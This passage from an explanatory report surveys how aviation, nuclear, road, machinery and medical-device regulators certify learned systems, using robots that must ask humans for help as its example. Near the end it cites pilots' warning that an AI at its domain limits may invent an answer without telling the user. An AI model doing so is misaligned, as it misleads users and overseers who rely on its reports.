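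Measuring how much of the code the tests run does not help either. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Developers also usually train a network on powerful computers and install it on much smaller ones, so they have to check that it behaves the same on both.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledged that the old method does not fully fit learned systems, because requirements may not completely describe what such systems do. The agency also insisted that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so developers have to supply other evidence.

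### A safety case for asking for help

A safety case can organise that evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, the claims that support it below, and the evidence at the bottom. Farrell and colleagues describe how engineers broke down the mission of an underwater pipe-inspection robot in this way.

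For a delivery robot in a hospital, the main claim might be: "Within its operational design domain, the robot asks for help in time whenever it needs help, and then either gets it or stops safely." The case would depend on all of these supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows what counts as needing help | hazard analysis, past failures | moderate |
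| The robot sends a request whenever its risk score passes the threshold | software tests, perhaps a proof | strong |
| The score passes the threshold in time in familiar kinds of trouble | staged faults, random checks | moderate |
| The score passes the threshold in time in unfamiliar kinds of trouble | staged surprises, results from similar robots | **weakest** |
| Supervisors answer correctly and in time | test requests during normal shifts | moderate |
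| If no answer comes, the robot stops safely | braking tests, a proof | strong |
| The robot runs the version that the team tested | release records | strong |

The evidence about unfamiliar problems is weak because the team can only stage surprises that somebody has thought of. Strong evidence for the other claims does not make up for this. If the team is 99% sure of each of those claims but only 70% sure of this one, it can be at most 70% sure of the main claim.

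The team could narrow the operational design domain, for example by keeping the robot out of wards, so that the robot encounters fewer unexpected situations. The team could also rely on a runtime guard instead of requests for human help, though a guard against collisions would not stop the robot from delivering the wrong medicine.

Zheng and colleagues list combining such different kinds of evidence as an open research problem. They warn that a good benchmark score for one network does not show that the whole system works or that it fails safely.

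A safety case can also end up justifying what its authors already believe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the hazard. A useful safety case therefore needs a reviewer who tries to find its weakest claim.

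### Aviation: low criticality and no learning in flight

EASA uses learning assurance as a substitute for tracing requirements to code. Its 2024 concept paper defines this as systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on new data. Developers must define the operational design domain precisely and show that their data represent it. They must also quantify how well test results carry over to new situations, a measure EASA calls a generalisation bound.

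Such a number can be much too weak for a critical function. By the 3/n rule, a network that makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent test cases could still have an error rate of 0.03%. At one decision a second, it could be wrong about once an hour. Not every wrong decision leads to a failure, but level C allows only one failure in 100,000 hours. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because the range of inputs is too large for any finite set of tests to cover.

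EASA therefore limits the harm that a network could do. Its 2024 guidance allows networks trained on labelled examples only at levels C and D, and those trained on unlabelled data only at level D. Engineers sometimes give a component a lower level because another component backs it up, but EASA does not yet allow this inside the part of a system that contains the network. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

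A robot that asks for help also fits awkwardly into EASA's scale of autonomy:

- At Level 1, the system advises a person, who takes all the actions.
- At Level 2, the system can act, but a person oversees it fully and can override it at any time.
- At Level 3, the system has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved.

A supervisor who looks at a robot only when it asks for help does not oversee it fully, so such a robot probably belongs in Level 3. The 2024 guidance covers neither Level 3 nor reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) added both in a draft published in June and open for comment until 12 August. The draft explores what the guidance might require, but it does not permit anyone to fly such a system.

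Binding rules are also still at the proposal stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications to put the EU's AI Act into effect in aviation, covering systems that assist or work with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

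In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal does not permit learning during operation. Developers can retrain a network offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process. They must also monitor the system in service and keep records that investigators can use.

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA states that putting a human "in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard, and suggests asking applicants whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. A developer would have to show, for example, that supervisors can still answer when many robots ask for help at once. Waymo's supervisors could not do this during the San Francisco blackout.

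The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), EASA's American counterpart, started with individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which no longer change, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt. The first approvals are for learned systems only. The FAA also prefers to start with low-criticality functions and to gain experience on drones, cargo flights and experimental aircraft.

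Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such project at Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA details of the network's design, operational design domain, training data and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how to show that the network complies with the existing rules at level D.

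This is a precedent, but for an easy case. The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can calculate the correct answer. They have no comparable way to calculate whether a robot in a strange situation needs help.

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, that both authorities could adopt. It covers only levels C and D because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

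The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses on how developers work and does not cover the finished network enough. It wants measurements of the network's errors, confidence and sensitivity to small changes in the input. It also distinguishes intended behaviour inside the operational design domain from unintended behaviour outside it. This approach is more informative for a rule about when to request help, because a careful development process can still produce a robot that does not ask when it should.

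### Nuclear plants: physics before learned models

In 2024, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assessed where its existing rules do not fit AI. Grosvenor and colleagues report that, in this assessment, the NRC expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. It also identifies problems with distribution shift, opaque reasoning, rare inputs and the lack of a test oracle, which is an independent way to determine whether an output is right. The rules robots use to decide when to ask for help usually lack a test oracle too.

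A gap assessment does not license or ban anything. The NRC has also proposed a rule for very small reactors, Part 57, in which it anticipates autonomous operation, but that does not mean it accepts a learned policy as the basis for safety. Grosvenor and colleagues see the nuclear, aviation and space documents as converging on one pattern, in which an independent check can block a learned component and a person can override it. They acknowledge that the documents differ in status and do not form a single certification system.

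The physics requirement applies to safety functions. A learning robot that photographs pipes raises much less serious concerns, as long as its failure cannot affect the reactor and nobody relies on its pictures alone to decide that a pipe is sound.

### Road vehicles: safety cases, type approval and recalls

UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its main author, is a voluntary standard based on a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists hazards and topics that the developer must address, including remote help, but does not set a required number of test miles or an acceptable crash rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives carmakers more specific guidance on data, training and testing for AI components. Following both does not guarantee a developer permission to drive on public roads.

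Many countries, including EU members, approve each type of vehicle before sale under United Nations regulations. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways while a driver remains available. The car must recognise all situations in which it needs to hand control back to the driver, a requirement very close to the subject of the safety case above. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre.

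The manufacturer has to declare the types of situation in which the car will ask for human help. An assessor can test the car in those situations, but cannot test whether the list is complete. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft combines a safety case with an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and monitoring after sale.

The United States has no such approval. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and lights. The federal regulator, NHTSA, investigates and oversees recalls afterwards. States decide who may operate driverless cars and can withdraw permission, as California did with its freeway ban. Since 2018, California has required driverless test cars to have a communication link to a remote operator. But when Senator Markey questioned the companies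 in February 2026, no federal safety standard governed remote helpers' training, workload or response times.

### Machinery: a duty to alert the supervisor

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers robots in factories and warehouses. Manufacturers cannot certify safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning without assessment by an outside body. Machines with self-evolving control must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The regulation therefore permits some learning after sale, within limits that the manufacturer has assessed in advance. Its wording leaves room for dispute about whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

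Autonomous mobile machines must alert their supervisor to present or impending dangers that require intervention, and must not operate while the supervisory function is off. This amounts to a legal duty to ask for help, but the regulation does not specify how many missed alerts are acceptable. A manufacturer would have to justify that figure in its risk assessment.

The EU's AI Act would have added further duties, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law agreed in May 2026, took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly to high-risk systems. According to Ståhl and Romani (2026) in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the European Commission has until August 2028 to move the safeguards into the Machinery Regulation. They say manufacturers can use technical standards in the meantime, but warn that standards cannot create protections missing from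 the law.

### Medical devices: approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. Under its guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time.

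A plan for a surgical robot might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, as long as the new version still asks for help in 99 of 100 staged emergencies and does no worse with any group of patients. The plan could not add a different type of surgery, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, so a device could in principle learn while in use, within approved limits.

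Choosing a test that remains informative is difficult. If developers retrain the robot many times and keep whichever version does best on the same 100 emergencies, the robot may become good at those and worse at others. A convincing test plan would need new cases for each update, and cases that reveal missed requests for help are hard to collect.

### Frozen, retrained or still learning

A frozen policy does not change after testing. A retrained policy changes in separate steps, each of which someone can test before release. A policy that learns in operation changes while it works, so the version that makes a mistake may be one that nobody tested. The position in late 2026 was:

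| Field | Frozen policy | Retrained policy | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | case by case, at levels C and D | through a controlled change process | excluded |
| Aviation, US | case by case, starting at low criticality | with new evidence | excluded from first approvals |
| Nuclear, US | no special route for AI; physics-based models expected in safety roles | no special route | no special route |
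| Road, UN rules | with type approval | re-approval if the change affects the approved functions | no special route |
| Road, US | self-certified, subject to state permits | no federal approval in advance | no specific federal ban |
| Machinery, EU from 2027 | allowed after assessment | new assessment after a substantial change | allowed within assessed limits |
| Medical devices, US | with FDA authorisation | new application, or within an authorised plan | possible within an authorised plan |

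Many of the robots in the experiments would count as retrained, not as learning in operation. Sirius, for example, installs a new policy after each round. EASA's rules could allow this if the developer tested every version, but a fleet that updated itself every night would need a very fast approval process. A request threshold that adjusts itself during operation, as in ConformalDAgger, is harder to classify. The policy may stay fixed while the threshold that protects people changes, so a certifier would have good reason to treat the threshold as part of the learning system.

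### How much proof to demand

Critics of strict certification argue that it compares new systems with perfection, when the alternative is often a tired or distracted person. Authorities license people without proving how they will behave in every situation. EASA accepts that some uses of AI reduce risks in ways that conventional methods cannot. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, give the example of finding casualties in poor visibility. They warn that certifying such a system twice, under different American and European rules, could delay it or make it too expensive to build.

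Delaying a system that would save lives also leads to deaths, though nobody can identify the people it would have saved. If a system would prevent 50 deaths a year, testing it for two more years before deployment means 100 more people die.

The opposing view is that good average performance does not excuse behaviour that nobody has examined. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical roles in aviation, and that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. Pilots have an interest in keeping people in the cockpit, but the argument does not depend on it. The association also warns that an AI system at the limits of its operational design domain may invent an answer without telling the user. A robot that did this would be failing to ask for help when it should.

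Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. The driver has no record showing what went wrong. Even if such forklifts caused fewer accidents overall, this worker would have faced a danger that nobody had examined, and the driver might get the blame. Ståhl and Romani want responsibility to stay with the companies that design, make and deploy the system.

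Part of the disagreement depends on how quickly someone would notice a hidden fault. Suppose the system that prevents 50 deaths a year has a 10% chance of having a serious fault, which the two years of extra testing would find. If the fault would kill 2,000 people before anyone stopped the system, early release would cause 200 deaths on average, twice the 100 that the delay would fail to prevent. If operators would catch the fault after 20 deaths, early release would cause only two deaths on average, far fewer than the delay.

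This calculation favours early use where failures are small and visible, such as a robot dropping parcels in a monitored warehouse, and caution where a robot can fail to ask for help many times without leaving any trace until somebody dies. However, it does not settle who should bear the risk. With driverless cars, the risk may fall on road workers.

At levels C and D, aviation authorities accept tests, data records and evidence about the development process as well as mathematical proof. The critics' strongest point is that at levels A and B, the most critical, EASA currently accepts no trained network, even when the developer has unusually good evidence. EASA's reason is that there is not yet an accepted method for judging such evidence. For a robot that asks for help, the method would have to include a way to estimate how often the robot fails to ask in unfamiliar situations.
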